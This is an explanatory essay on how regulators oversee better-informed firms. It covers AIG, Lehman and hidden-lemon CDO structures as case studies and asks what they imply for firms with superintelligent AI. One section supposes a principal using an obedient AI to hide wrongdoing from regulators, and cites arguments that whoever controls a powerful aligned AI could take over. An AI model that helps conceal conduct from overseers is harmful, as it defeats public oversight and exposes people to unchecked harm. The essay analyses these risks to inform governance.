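# When regulated firms know more than their regulators: past cases and what they predict for firms with superintelligent AI

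## Why regulators know less than the firms they regulate

A regulator is a public body, such as a food inspectorate, aviation authority, bank supervisor or medicines agency, that checks whether the firms in an industry follow the rules and often writes some of those rules. Many can only inspect and punish, but some also hold a veto. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, makes a company run experiments on a new medicine, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) calls this combination of compulsory experiments and a veto "approval regulation" in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The FDA also inspects factories, regulates advertising and collects reports of side effects once a drug is on the market.

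Even with those powers, the FDA knows less than the companies it oversees. The company runs the trials and assembles the dossier that the FDA uses to make its decision. According to Carpenter, the agency watches the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company but with less precision, and a company sometimes has trial records that the agency does not. Most regulators are in a worse position. A factory inspector, for example, sees the factory only on the day of the visit, while the manager sees it every day. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not.

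Money widens the gap between what firms and their regulators know. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), cites an April 2025 report in which the US Government Accountability Office described a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise and attributed it partly to uncompetitive pay. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) adds that firms already work with tools their regulators cannot match, and that advanced AI may widen the difference.

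Within the limits of the law, the firm also decides what information to give the regulator and when. *Seeking Truth for Power*, by Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, opens with a line from a 1950 decision in which the US Supreme Court described an agency's power to get information from those "most interested in not doing so". *Securing Truth for Power*, a 2004 working paper by Coglianese and colleagues, gives one reason why whole industries stay quiet. A firm cannot take back a fact it has disclosed, and the regulator can use that fact to write rules for everyone in the sector, so competitors have reason to punish a firm that talks.

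### Four gaps with four remedies

The claim that regulators know less than firms covers several separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes there is a data gap, meaning that the regulated party holds facts the regulator cannot see. A restaurant inspector who visits twice a year has only the staff's own log to show the fridge's temperature on other days. Compulsory reports, surprise visits and legal protection for cooks who complain all help. Independent measurement, which does not depend on the regulated party's data or cooperation, is better still. For example, the inspector might buy a meal as an ordinary customer and send it to a laboratory.

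In a skill gap, the regulator has the facts but lacks the expertise to interpret them. For example, a small town's building officer might receive two hundred pages of structural calculations for a footbridge and be unable to tell whether they are right. He needs an engineer, preferably one independent of the firm that designed the bridge, rather than more documents.

A tax office may hold every return and employ auditors who can read them, yet have only enough auditors to examine one return in a hundred. This is a resource gap, meaning a shortage of people, money or time. The office needs a bigger budget or a better way of choosing which returns to examine.

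Sometimes a regulator knows enough to act but lacks the authority or the will, and more information won't fix either problem. Suppose a council's noise officer stands outside a bar at midnight and hears the breach herself. The by-law may give her no power to close the bar, in which case the council can change it. Or she may have the power but prefer not to use it because the owner pays for the summer festival.

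Agencies often have several of these four problems at once. One scholar whom Dickinson quotes names three of them, writing that existing agencies lack the "legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. Agencies in that position often delegate part of the checking to the regulated party's own staff or models.

A gap in regulators' knowledge can also keep them from closing other gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this problem for AI systems that a company uses only internally. To establish jurisdiction, officials must know how much computing power went into training a system, what it can do and what the company uses it for, but they cannot compel the company to tell them until they have jurisdiction. New York law eases this problem a little by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they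 develop or operate an advanced model in the state. California's equivalent law, SB 53, has no registration duty, so officials have to work out for themselves which developers it covers.

The easiest mistake is to treat a regulator's lack of skill as a lack of data, because a law that forces disclosure looks like action. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that, for AI, disclosure can in principle remove trade secrecy but does not close the gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can understand.

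### Ignorance and capture

Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He and the economists who followed him reasoned that a rule may be worth millions to each of five firms but a few cents to each citizen, so only the firms organise.

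An agency that fails to act only because it is ignorant would act if it had the missing facts and the expertise to understand them, whereas a captured agency would still find a reason to wait.

In practice, regulators' ignorance leads to capture. Officials who know they lack knowledge turn to the people who have it. Dickinson observes that these are usually the dominant firms, which can present their own internal practices as the industry's "best practices" and leave smaller competitors struggling to comply. He adds that hiring experts would solve only part of the problem, since much of what matters (how users behave, how a firm weighs one risk against another) is local knowledge that nobody has written down. He concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to general law on fraud, contract and injury. That avoids the capture of a specialist agency, but a court starts out as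 ignorant as any agency and usually hears the facts after the harm.

Keeping officials at a distance from industry also deprives them of information. Coglianese and colleagues argue that regulators get much of their best information through informal, less visible contact, because other firms would retaliate against an open informant. This contact invites capture but also helps fill the data gap, so a rule of total transparency would remove both the risk of capture and a source of information.

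### What a secret is worth

Economists developed the theory of this problem largely by studying monopolies such as water and electric utilities. The government wants to keep the price close to cost, but the company knows its costs better than the government does. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best policy for a regulator who must rely on the company's own cost report to set prices and subsidies.

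In a hypothetical case, a government orders factories to install a filter and compensates each owner for the cost. Installation costs $2 million at some factories and $6 million at others, and only the owner knows the cost at his factory. If the regulator pays everyone $2 million, the owners of high-cost factories shut down or refuse. If it pays whatever owners claim, the owner of a low-cost factory claims $6 million and keeps $4 million. Economists call this surplus an information rent. The owner earns it only because the regulator cannot tell his factory from a high-cost one.

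Now suppose the regulator checks some of the claims. Let *p* be the chance that a check exposes a false claim, and let *F* be everything the owner then loses, refund included. Lying brings him 4 million and costs him *p* × *F* on average, so honesty pays only if

*p* × *F* ≥ 4 million.

If cheating gains a firm's owner 4 million, a penalty of 8 million is enough to deter him when the chance of detection is 50%. When the chance falls to 5%, the penalty has to be 80 million. If his whole business is worth 50 million, he cannot pay that, and once the chance of detection drops below 8% (4 divided by 50), no fine the state can collect will deter him. The regulator then has to threaten a penalty other than a fine, or get better at detection.

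The condition assumes that the owner cares only about money. A smaller penalty will deter the many owners who are honest or who fear disgrace more than a fine. A manager who expects to change jobs before the audit may need a larger penalty. The closest published model to this example is in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), where the regulator audits a firm that reports high costs and orders a refund if the costs turn out lower.

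In 1986 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled a regulator who sees what a firm finally spent, but not how efficient the firm is by nature or how hard its manager tried to save. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the model in *Jean Tirole* (2014), its background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize. The regulator's best option is to offer a menu of contracts. The manager announces an expected cost, and the regulator promises a lump sum plus a fraction *b* of any overrun. If *b* is 1, the state covers the whole overrun and the manager has no reason to economise. If *b* is 0, the price is fixed and the firm keeps every dollar it saves. The most efficient firms choose the fixed price, the rest choose contracts with *b* between 0 and 1, and each firm's choice reveals its type. Every type except the least efficient still collects an information rent, which is extra profit the public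 pays because the regulator can't observe the firm's efficiency directly.

In this theory, auctioning the right to run the monopoly reduces the bill, and so does benchmarking, in which the regulator compares a firm with similar firms. The regulator has an advantage over any single owner here because it can compare thirty factories. The theory also covers capture, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes as collusion between agency and firm. In the filter example, the owner of a cheap factory has up to 4 million to spend on keeping an official quiet.

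The models assume, generously, that the regulator knows what it does not know. In them, the cost is either 2 million or 6 million, and the regulator only has to find out which. Drug reviewers are in a similar position because, as Carpenter notes, they have long lists of known harms, such as liver damage, and good statistics for each. But a regulator cannot design an audit for a fact it does not suspect exists.

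### The question that AI raises

Superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, is hypothetical. Much AI safety research is about whether people could get such a system to do what they want. If they could, the result would be obedient AI, which reliably carries out its principal's instructions, including harmful ones. The principal here is the person or organisation giving the instructions, though economists use the word for the regulator in the models above, which is close to the opposite role.

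Some hold that if an AI does what its operator wants, the remaining danger is a matter of governing the operator. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes "direct alignment", in which an AI pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from "social alignment", in which it takes into account everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a man builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system works exactly as he intended, so changing the outcome means changing what he may do, through law, markets or social norms.

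The stakes rise with the power of the system. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that people in control of a fully aligned AI strong enough to dominate humanity could take over if they chose, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with so much power. Boaz Barak's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) is more hopeful. Barak assumes that engineers will make superintelligent AI that follows the intent of its instructions and reports truthfully on its own reasoning, but he still lists monopoly and the surveillance state among the risks. He expects that governments would not deploy an AI that leaked evidence of illegal spying as Edward Snowden did, even though disobedient employees have historically been essential in protecting the public. A firm that replaces its staff with obedient AI would likewise lose the people who might have reported it to regulators.

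In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that anyone can guarantee AI systems' obedience across open-ended conditions. Even if someone could, he argues, serious harm might still emerge from the interaction of many well-behaved systems, with no single principal to hold responsible. This is a fair objection to the claim that governing principals would be enough, but not to the weaker claim that it would be necessary.

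Even the weaker claim assumes that public institutions can oversee someone far better informed than they are. A law against a dangerous project does little if nobody outside the project knows about it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It proposes mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection, with resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses as a further option. In the filter example, a principal who could use superintelligent AI to hide what he did would push *p* towards zero. Barak sees a possible gain for oversight, because an AI that always reports truthfully is a better witness than most employees, and the law could open a government AI's records to the public. A regulator would benefit only if the law let it question the AI and the principal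 could not order the AI to stay silent.

No regulator has yet faced a firm with superintelligent AI, but past cases in which firms had a smaller advantage over their regulators offer evidence about what to expect. The useful cases meet two conditions. The regulated firm had better data, more skilled staff or more money than its regulator, and enough came out afterwards to establish what the firm hid, how outsiders learned of it and what narrowed the gap. Derivatives before 2008 (including those of the insurer AIG), bank risk models, drug trials, Volkswagen's diesel engines, Boeing's 737 MAX and the large technology platforms all qualify. Today's AI developers also belong on the list, although their case is still unfolding.

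The second condition skews the sample because it excludes deceptions that nobody has discovered. The known cases are those where concealment eventually failed, so they may make detection look easier than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because when an inspector spots a fault in time, the result is a corrected form rather than a scandal, and few people write about it. Cases in which regulators built their own analysis, such as the stress tests that bank supervisors run, only partly correct for this. Readers can't use these cases to estimate how often firms deceive their regulators, but they can learn that a particular method of concealment worked against a particular regulator, and for how long.

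## Over-the-counter derivatives before 2008: AIG, Lehman and the missing data

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose a baker agrees in March to buy flour from a miller in September for $40,000. If the flour is selling for $45,000 by then, the contract is worth $5,000 to the baker, and the miller loses the same amount. Traders call the $40,000 the notional value. The trillions of dollars quoted for derivatives markets are usually notional values, and the parties stand to gain or lose far less.

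On an exchange, derivatives contracts are standardised and prices are public. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, so that if one fails the other still gets paid. In over-the-counter trades, two parties agree the terms privately, and in the 1990s they mostly did so by telephone. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, said that over-the-counter trades had taken place out of sight of market regulators since 1981. He then headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that oversees trading in futures, which are derivatives traded on exchanges.

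### How a swap produces a demand for cash

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a loan. Take a bank that owns a bond with a face value of $100 million. It pays an insurer $200,000 a year, and the insurer promises to cover the loss if the bond defaults. The bank also wants some assurance that the insurer will have the money, so the contract has a collateral clause. When the bond's market price drops, the insurer must deposit cash equal to the fall, less an allowance that depends on the insurer's own credit rating. In this simplified contract the allowance is $10 million at the top rating, AAA, $5 million at AA and nothing at A. The deposit is

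*C* = *N* × (1 − *P*) − *T*

where *N* is the face value, *P* the price as a fraction of it and *T* the allowance. If the result is negative, the insurer deposits nothing.

At a price of 0.92 the bond has lost $8 million, and an AAA insurer owes no deposit. If a rating agency cuts the insurer to AA, the insurer owes $3 million, with no change in the bond. If the price then falls to 0.70, the deposit rises to $25 million, or 125 years of premiums. A further cut to A makes it $30 million. The bond still hasn't missed a payment, and if it eventually pays in full the insurer gets the whole deposit back, but the insurer has to find the cash now. A firm that is struggling to raise cash is likely to be downgraded, which increases the deposit again.

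### The 1998 request for comment and the 2000 Act

For years it was unclear whether US law treated swaps as futures, which had to be traded on an exchange. In 1989 the CFTC said most swaps were not suitable for regulation as futures. In 1993, using a power Congress had just given it, the agency exempted swaps that large parties negotiated individually. But according to the consumer group Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, master agreements from the dealers' trade association had made swaps increasingly alike by the mid-1990s, which reopened the question of whether many of them were legal.

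In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, published a concept release, a set of questions that an agency asks the public before it proposes any rule. The release was meant partly to gather data, and its text in the Federal Register (1998) shows how little the agency had. The CFTC took the size of the market from the trade association's own survey, which put interest-rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion notional in mid-1997. To estimate what those contracts were actually worth, it used a rule of thumb from Congress's auditors, about 3% of notional, or some $860 billion.

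The other financial regulators objected to the agency asking at all. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued a joint statement against the release the day it came out. They were partly concerned that an official hint that swaps might be futures could give losing parties an excuse to walk away from trillions of dollars of contracts, because courts would not enforce futures made off an exchange.

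That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. It held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion on a few billion dollars of capital, and each bank that traded with it knew only its own contracts with the fund. The Federal Reserve pressed the fund's creditors to rescue it with private money. This seemed to demonstrate Born's point, but within weeks Congress barred the CFTC from making new swap rules for about six months.

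The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) then gave Congress a plan from the same agencies, with Born no longer at the CFTC. It argued that professional traders did not need the protection that the public needs. Congress generally followed the plan in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which confirmed that swaps were exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* calls the Act the most sweeping change to derivatives law since 1974. Gensler, then a Treasury official, later said that supporters of the exemption had also claimed that the dealers already had regulators, that expert traders would discipline one another, that swaps were too individual for central clearing, and that business would move abroad. He told the inquiry that "we should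 have done more".

At this stage the main obstacle was a lack of authority and will. One agency had wanted to close the data gap, but other regulators had not, and Congress took away its power to try. Still, the importance of Born's release can be overstated. Credit default swaps were new in 1998, and the release was about swaps in general. Even if it had led to central clearing, AIG's mortgage swaps might have stayed outside it because they were among the least standardised contracts in the market. A duty to report them would have helped more.

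The missing data mattered because the market had grown so much. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), the panel that Congress appointed to explain the crisis, date the first corporate credit default swaps to 1994 and their standard terms to 1999. Gensler put the notional value of all credit default swaps at just under $10 trillion in 2004 and about $60 trillion at the end of 2007. According to the CFTC, all over-the-counter derivatives grew from $111 trillion to $596 trillion between 2001 and 2007, while exchange-traded contracts grew from $19 trillion to $43 trillion.

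### What AIG Financial Products sold

Before the crisis, American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurer, with more than $1 trillion in assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) had traded derivatives since 1987, and AIG guaranteed its obligations. The *June Oversight Report* (2010) of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the bailouts, describes how AIG's AAA rating let AIGFP borrow cheaply and get easier collateral terms than its competitors could.

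By 2007 AIGFP had sold credit protection on $527 billion of debt. Most of this went to European banks that wanted to hold less capital, in deals that a later AIG chief executive called a "balance sheet rental". Under the rules then, a bank with $1 billion of loans might have to set aside $80 million against losses. If the bank bore the first $80 million of losses and AIGFP insured the rest, the bank could set aside much less.

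The part that brought down the company was smaller. In *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, Hester Peirce (2014) puts it at $78.2 billion at the end of 2007. It covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds whose investors take losses in a fixed order. The bonds here were largely backed by home loans. AIGFP insured the top slice, known as super senior, which would lose money only after losses had wiped out the slices below it, including one already rated AAA.

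AIGFP began writing swaps on these CDOs in 2004. In December 2005 it decided to stop taking new business tied to subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, because it thought lending standards were slipping. It kept its existing swaps and hedged almost none of them. Managers of some of the CDOs could replace old mortgages with new ones, so loans of the kind AIGFP had decided to avoid got into pools it was already insuring.

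The unit's model estimated whether enough borrowers would default for losses to reach the top slice. That estimate may have been right, since AIGFP recorded its first loss from an actual default only in the last quarter of 2008, and the amount was $15 million. But AIGFP could owe collateral before any default, because the amount it owed depended on AIG's credit rating, the CDO's credit rating and the CDO's market value. All three fell in 2007 and 2008.

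In mid-2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs, one of the unit's customers, asked for more cash. AIG replied that a frozen market was distorting prices, and it was able to negotiate for some months. Then rating agencies downgraded the CDOs, and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reported huge losses on similar holdings, which made AIG's valuations hard to defend. ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* reports that AIG's collateral requirements rose from $850 million in June 2007 to $16.5 billion a year later. On 15 September 2008 the agencies downgraded AIG again, and it could not raise an estimated $18 billion more. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion the next day, and total government support eventually reached $182 billion. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, just 125 of the unit's roughly 44,000 contracts drove the losses.

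### What the supervisor examined

State insurance regulators had no jurisdiction over AIGFP. The only agency that could look at the whole of AIG was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings banks ("thrifts"). It had the job because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000, which held 0.14% of the group's assets.

Examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) reviewed AIGFP between April and July 2007, when subprime mortgages were already in trouble, and they had a lot of data. The agency's *Targeted Review* (2007) records that the super-senior swaps had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in a year and that some CDO managers could substitute newer mortgages. It also records that AIGFP's main risk systems showed zero risk for these swaps, because past data implied that the chance of a loss was "statistically infinitesimal". The examiners accepted the unit's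 supplementary check, a simulation that placed the insured slice above the worst loss expected with 99.85% confidence. They rated the risk of the swaps as low and put off a close look at subprime until 2008.

The examiners' figure for the subprime exposure, $25.2 billion, was AIGFP's own estimate. In September 2008 AIG's filings showed $55 billion of insured CDOs with at least some subprime content. The two numbers may measure different things, but the examiners had no figure of their own to compare with the firm's. The published text, which the agency partly redacted, also does not consider the cash that AIG might have to hand over if prices fell. The examiners discussed collateral clauses and credit triggers only as protection for AIGFP against its trading partners.

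C.K. Lee, who ran the OTS team responsible for AIG, told ProPublica afterwards that "we missed the impact" of the collateral triggers. His team had sampled some of the contracts and knew about the provisions, but it regarded the swaps as "fairly benign" because the premiums were low and the underlying securities had top ratings. Scott Polakoff, later acting director of the OTS, told Congress that the agency should have made AIG stop selling the swaps and start reducing the portfolio before December 2005.

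So the 2007 review was limited by the examiners' skill rather than by a lack of documents. They already had the contracts they needed to work out how much cash AIG would owe if the CDOs fell to, say, 70 cents on the dollar. The agency was also thinly staffed. An audit in March 2007 found that it had one insurance specialist for several insurers. But it was evidently able to act firmly on a business it understood. In June 2007 it took formal enforcement action against AIG's tiny savings bank over abusive mortgage lending and made AIG reserve $128 million for the borrowers.

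By early 2008 the OTS had less excuse for ignorance. AIG's auditor had found a serious weakness in how the company valued the swaps, and in March the OTS downgraded its rating of AIG. Lee asked for a corrective plan within 30 days, but AIG missed the deadline. In April he moved to another post and the agency disbanded his unit. OTS staff did not begin to review AIG's plan until August. The agency never took formal enforcement action over the swaps.

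In *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, Finn (2010), a regional director of the OTS, defended the agency. He argued that Congress had designed the agency's powers to protect the savings bank, which never did business with AIGFP, and that no authority regulated credit default swaps. He added that AIG's models had hidden some of the risk, and that rating agencies and the auditor had generally accepted their assumptions.

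### What AIG's own managers did not know

The examiners relied on assurances from people at the company who did not understand the position either. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, the head of AIGFP, told investors that he could not imagine a realistic scenario in which the unit lost a dollar on the swaps. In December AIG's chief executive put the probability of an economic loss at close to zero. Peirce writes that executives at the parent company did not know that collateral demands depended on the value of the underlying securities, and so had not prepared the cash to meet them.

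Joseph St. Denis, a former SEC accountant who joined AIGFP in 2006 to repair its accounting controls, might have warned of the problem. He resigned in September 2007 and later told Congress that Cassano had deliberately kept him away from valuing the swaps because he "would pollute the process". This is only his account, and prosecutors closed their investigation of the unit in 2010 without bringing charges. But it fits the auditor's finding that AIGFP did not share information properly with its parent's risk managers.

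This fits poorly with economic models in which a firm knows its own costs and the regulator must get it to report them truthfully. A penalty for false reports does not help if the people reporting believe what they say. Trading partners such as Goldman had better information than AIG, because they had read the collateral clauses and kept their own prices for the CDOs. A supervisor who asked a few of them what AIG would owe if those prices fell 30% would probably have learned more than AIG's board knew.

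### Firms that chose their supervisor

AIG's choice of businesses helped put it under the OTS. A 1999 law let banks, insurers and securities firms combine, and the mix of businesses a firm chose largely determined which agency would oversee it. A former Senate Banking Committee lawyer told PropPublica there was "a stampede" of firms seeking thrift charters so that the OTS would supervise them. The OTS also supervised General Electric, General Motors and parts of Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch.

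The OTS competed for the role. European law required foreign conglomerates to have a supervisor of equivalent standard at home, and OTS officials lobbied their European counterparts to recognize the agency as one. They won that recognition for AIG in January 2007. As a result, AIGFP, which did much of its business in London, escaped most scrutiny by Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had expertise in financial markets and had been warning publicly about credit derivatives. In 2006 the OTS director told Congress that he was working to spare American firms added regulation in Europe.

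Nobody has proved that AIG opened its savings bank to get a lenient regulator, and AIGFP was selling credit default swaps before the OTS became AIG's regulator. The agency's incentives matter more than AIG's motive. The OTS could gain firms and prestige by promising light supervision, and it had no comparable reward for hiring derivatives specialists. Earlier choices by Congress and the firms therefore partly caused the skill gap in the 2007 review.

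### Lehman's derivatives book

The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008 set off the worst of the panic. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that a month earlier, the New York Fed was still seeking information on the exposures that Lehman's derivatives contracts created. In the same month, New York Fed staff met the Office of Thrift Supervision's examiner for AIG to get data on that company too.

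Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts and 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*. To find out which banks its failure would hurt, officials had to work out what each trading partner would be owed after offsetting gains against losses, usually subsidiary by subsidiary. No central register of swaps existed, though US law has since required one. Lehman's management wasn't working this out for its own use either. In August it decided against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, partly for fear that planning for failure would bring it on, and it hired them only on 10 September.

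The New York Fed probably could not have learned enough in that last month. Even after the bankruptcy, when courts and creditors were examining the records, the contracts of some large institutions took years to terminate. Fleming and Sarkar, who work at the New York Fed, cite an estimate that the abrupt filing destroyed up to $75 billion of value, including 70% of the $48 billion owed to Lehman on derivatives. Others believe that trading partners had inflated their claims and that the real loss was small. It is clearer that Lehman's partners in centrally cleared contracts mostly got their money, while many over-the-counter partners lost heavily.

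The binding gap in August 2008 was therefore data, with a resource gap close behind it. The data gap was an old one. LTCM had shown ten years earlier that the failure of one heavily indebted trader could leave officials guessing who was exposed, and the near-collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 had shown it again. (Lehman also hid some of its debt with an accounting device called Repo 105, but an honest balance sheet would not have shown who owed what on the swaps.)

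### Knowledge, power or will

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the New York Fed did not clearly understand the system they oversaw, in good part because key markets were opaque. These agencies thought risk had spread out when it had become concentrated. But the Commission rejected the view that regulators lacked the power to protect the system. "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it," it wrote, adding that they could have asked for authority where they lacked it.

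Some agencies can have lacked power while others failed to use the power they had. The Commission's main example of unused power is the Federal Reserve's failure to set standards for mortgage lending. It also cites the SEC's failure to require more capital at the investment banks, the New York Fed's tolerance of excesses at Citigroup, and policymakers' failure to stop runaway mortgage securitisation. None of these examples is about swaps. Congress had taken power over swaps away from regulators in 2000, and the one agency chair who had sought more of it had been defeated.

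The evidence is mixed on whether the OTS had the power to restrain AIG. The Congressional Oversight Panel says in one place that the OTS had the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risk, and in another that the swaps were outside the agency's authority, a view it got from the OTS. The statute let the agency restrict a parent company's activities if they seriously threatened the savings bank, which is a narrow test. But Polakoff admitted that his agency should have ordered AIG to stop, which implies that it could have. Even so, the Panel doubted that the OTS or a better regulatory structure could have prevented a build-up of risk that AIG's own managers failed to understand.

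Four of the ten commissioners dissented from the Commission's report. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas objected that weak American regulation could not explain why banks also failed in European countries with different rules, and they put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble. Peter Wallison blamed US government housing policy for encouraging millions of risky mortgages. If either view is right, better oversight of derivatives would not have prevented the crisis. It might still have kept AIG from taking on so much of the loss, and neither dissent does much to excuse what the OTS missed.

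Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, makes a different objection. AIG had more than 400 regulators around the world, she writes, and needed better risk management rather than another regulator. Her main evidence comes from AIG's life insurers, which were outside AIGFP. They lent out securities they owned in return for cash, which they had to repay or renew about every two weeks on average. This is normally a safe way to earn a little extra, but AIG invested much of the cash in longer-term mortgage bonds. When borrowers wanted the cash back in September 2008, AIG could not sell the bonds for what it had paid. Borrowers asked for about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September.

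The insurers' supervisors had the right expertise and did better than AIGFP's, though not well enough. New York's regulator noticed the mortgage bonds in mid-2006 but accepted them because they were rated AAA. The Texas regulator found them in mid-2007, demanded monthly reports and began winding the programme down, from a peak of $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008. In November 2007 it told the OTS about the problem, including $1 billion of paper losses, and also spoke privately to OTS officials. The OTS did not follow up. It was responsible for the whole group and had the facts about both businesses that were about to drain AIG's cash, but nobody there added together the two businesses' demands for cash.

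That supports Peirce's point that having many regulators is no protection. It is weaker support for her remedy, which is to let such companies fail so that the rest learn from markets to manage risk. For years AIG's trading partners had accepted its AAA rating in place of collateral. Once they had doubts, each protected itself by demanding cash, and those demands drained the company.

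## Complexity as a way to avoid scrutiny: tampered securities, Enron and Repo 105

AIG's examiners had the swap contracts and misread them, but nobody had written those contracts to confuse an examiner. Other firms have made their affairs hard to follow on purpose. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two cases apart, because they can learn little from a file's length about why it is long.

Most complexity serves a customer. An airline that buys fuel at ten airports in four currencies may want a contract with forty clauses, and would be worse off if the seller removed any of them. Complexity added to defeat inspection does nothing for the customer. A restaurant owner might run his takings through six companies that all bank at the same branch. He would pay six sets of accounting fees, and his only benefit would be that a tax inspector had to reconcile six sets of books.

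One sign of deliberate complexity is a firm paying extra for a roundabout route when a direct one would meet the same commercial need. Another is timing, since a structure that appears just before a reporting date and vanishes just after it probably exists to affect the report. A third is a benefit that would disappear if the firm described the structure to regulators and investors in one plain paragraph. Internal emails are usually the best evidence, but regulators usually get them last. None of these signs is conclusive alone, because firms also take roundabout routes to save tax lawfully or out of habit.

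### How a seller can hide bad loans in plain sight

In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) described a kind of tampering that buyers could not find even if they saw every document. Their argument starts from why CDOs, the kind of pooled debt behind AIG's losses, are useful.

A shorter 2011 article of the same title gives the example of a bank with 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and the chance of default is 10%, so the pool is worth $90 million on average. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million paid, called the senior slice, and keeps the rest. If defaults are independent, the buyer loses money only when more than 20 loans default, which has a chance of about one in 1,000.

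If the true default rate is 15% and only the bank knows, the pool is worth $5 million less, but the senior slice loses only about $150,000 of its expected value. (The article gives the slice a 99.9% chance of full payment in this case, but that figure is for a 10% default rate. At 15% the chance is about 93%.) The buyer therefore doesn't need to know much about the mortgages. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved a general version of this in 2005 for a seller with a single pool.

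Arora and colleagues changed two assumptions. In their model, the bank sells thousands of CDOs instead of one, and its loans come in classes, such as New Jersey loans to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for goods whose faults only the seller can see. In the simplest version, lemon loans always default and every other loan defaults half the time. Buyers know roughly how many lemon classes to expect, but only the bank knows which they are.

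Each CDO in this version holds *D* loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless defaults exceed a threshold. If *D* is 10,000, a pool without lemons averages 5,000 defaults, with a standard deviation of √*D*/2, or 50. With a threshold of 5,150, three standard deviations above the average, the CDO fails about once in 700 times. If 600 of the loans are lemons, which all default, the other 9,400 average 4,700 defaults and the expected total is 5,300. The CDO then fails almost every time, although 94% of its loans are as good as before.

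If 1% of a bank's loans are lemons and the bank spreads them evenly, at about 100 per CDO, roughly one CDO in 45 would fail. If it instead put 600 into every tenth CDO and about 44 into each of the others, at least a tenth of all the CDOs would fail. The bank gains if buyers pay the same price either way. Arora and colleagues call the loaded CDOs a booby trap.

To look for a trap, a buyer can draw a dot for each class of loans and a dot for each CDO, with a line wherever a CDO contains a loan from that class. If the bank planted a trap instead of allocating loans at random, some small group of classes will have too many lines to some small group of CDOs. The buyer doesn't know which classes are lemons, so to be certain they would have to test every possible group. Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post about the result, gives the example of 1,000 CDOs built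 from 1,000 classes. If 20 of the classes are lemons, there are more than 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20. A computer that tested a billion billion groups a second would need about ten million billion years.

Arora and colleagues survey several cleverer methods, such as counting how many classes each pair of CDOs shares, but find a wide range of cases in which the cluster is dense enough to ruin the CDOs and too sparse for any known method to detect. They compare finding the cluster with factoring. It is easy to multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding those two factors from the product is harder, and nobody knows a practical way to do it for a number with 1,000 digits.

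This can cost honest sellers money. In one calculation, a bank holds loans worth $90 million that would be worth $100 million if none were lemons. (The original figures are percentages; the dollar amounts are for illustration.) The bank needs cash and values a dollar of loans at 90 cents, so it loses $9 million if it can't sell. If it sells the loans directly, it loses $6.2 million, because it has to hold most of them back to persuade buyers that they are good. Selling a single well-designed CDO cuts the loss to about $1 million. If there are many CDOs and buyers can check them for traps, the loss is $2.3 million. If buyers can't check, they assume the worst and the loss is $8.5 million, more than the $6.2 million the bank would lose if CDOs did not exist.

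### How much the result proves

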